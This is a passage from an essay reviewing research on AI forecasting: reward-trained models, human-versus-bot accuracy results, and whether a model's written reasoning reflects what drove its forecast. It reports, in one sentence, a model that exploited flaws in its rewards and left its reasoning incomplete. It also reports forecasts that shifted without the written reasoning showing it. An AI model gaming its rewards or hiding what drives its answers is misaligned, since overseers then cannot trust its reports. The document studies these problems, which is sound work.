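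Ye and colleagues also tested judgement separately from research by giving models fixed sets of articles. With the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. The articles the trained model found improved other models' scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from how the model used the evidence.

When the model was given no articles, the closest equivalent to an off-the-cuff forecast, training improved its score from 0.801 to 0.765. Equal odds would have scored 0.771, so the model may have mainly learned to avoid confident guesses on these questions. A short formula could have the same effect, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for comparing this kind of training with a separate formula that corrects a model's probabilities.

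Such a formula couldn't explain all of the improvement, though. Making every forecast less extreme doesn't change which answer gets the highest probability, and on Forecast-Dojo the trained model's top answer was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%.

Training on outcomes doesn't always help. When Ye and colleagues applied the method from the open-ended study to the same model, its score on Forecast-Dojo worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 (lower is better). The model had been trained on articles it hadn't gathered itself, and in the test it searched less than the untrained model.

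### Forecasts with and without written reasoning

Models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out something that affected the answer, as the shoppers' explanations did in Nisbett and Wilson's study. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested how much the written reasoning matters by forcing a model to answer at once. The immediate answer matched the model's usual answer on 67% of questions, and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. In 119 cases, the model's forecast shifted but its written reasoning didn't reflect the change. A probe, a simple program that reads the model's internal activity, still detected it.

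Written reasoning can still influence a forecast, even if it doesn't fully explain where the forecast came from. In *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning* (2025), a model's forecasts of numerical trends got worse when researchers gave it reasoning from a different case or reversed the reasoning's conclusions. But rewards alone may not teach a model to reason properly. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained to reason before predicting which of two research ideas would work better. When trained only with rewards, the model exploited flaws in them and left its reasoning incomplete, so the researchers first trained it on examples of written reasoning.

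It is also hard to be sure that a model hasn't reasoned in writing. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 models to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. One highly accurate model seemed to gain 2.7 points from reasoning when the baseline was asking it for a direct answer, but 16.0 points when the baseline was forcing one. Schoenegger and colleagues' control prompt didn't forbid reasoning, so their comparison may understate the value of reasoning.

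### How AI compares with the best people

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

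The summer result implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so it can't show whether the professionals or the bots are ahead, but the large human lead of 2025 is gone. Individual skill still matters, as four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Using more bots wasn't enough to close the gap, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

According to FutureSearch, which also competed, a bot called laertes won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a major contest in which people and bots forecast the same questions. In the previous Cup, humans took the top two places and an AI system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on who wins.

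The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, using its own set of questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes it, arguing that an AI system that relies on market prices will follow the market when it overreacts to news, while superforecasters can keep their forecasts steady. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but copying a market price would show little about judgement. The objection applies less to the Metaculus tournaments because Metaculus has stopped bots from seeing the human crowd's forecast, although some builders still look for similar questions on prediction markets.

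*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) found that AI agents did worse than a constant forecast of 50% on about a quarter of questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who was 75% sure of every answer would do so just as often, so this rate alone doesn't show that the agents forecast badly.

### A skill that people can copy but not read

Anyone with the file of a trained model's weights can copy the model's skill exactly. In one sense the file is a complete statement of the method, because a person could do the same calculations by hand. But at one multiplication per second, working through 14 billion weights would take more than 400 years for each word or part of a word. People can therefore store and share forecasting skill without an explanation that anyone can use.

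Most of the bot builders Dhawka and colleagues interviewed relied on general-purpose models, and several said their bots improved simply because those models did. This suggests that a learner can pick up much of what a good forecaster needs from written material, even if a page of rules isn't enough. Models are trained on text about far more governments than Karim could ever read about. Developers also train them in other ways, so that text may not account for all of their skill.

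None of this reveals how Karim forecasts, since a bot may match his accuracy by a completely different method.

Researchers may also still be able to put a trained model's skill into words, because they can test a model much more thoroughly than they can test Karim. They could change one line in a news file, ask for a new forecast, and repeat this thousands of times to find out how much each cue matters. They could then write a guide from the results and give it to the untrained version of the same model. In Ye and colleagues' study, the gap between the two versions was about 0.06 when both read the same articles. If the guide closed that gap, training would have found rules that people can write down. If several careful guides left most of the gap, the skill would probably consist of too many small adjustments to fit into a readable text.
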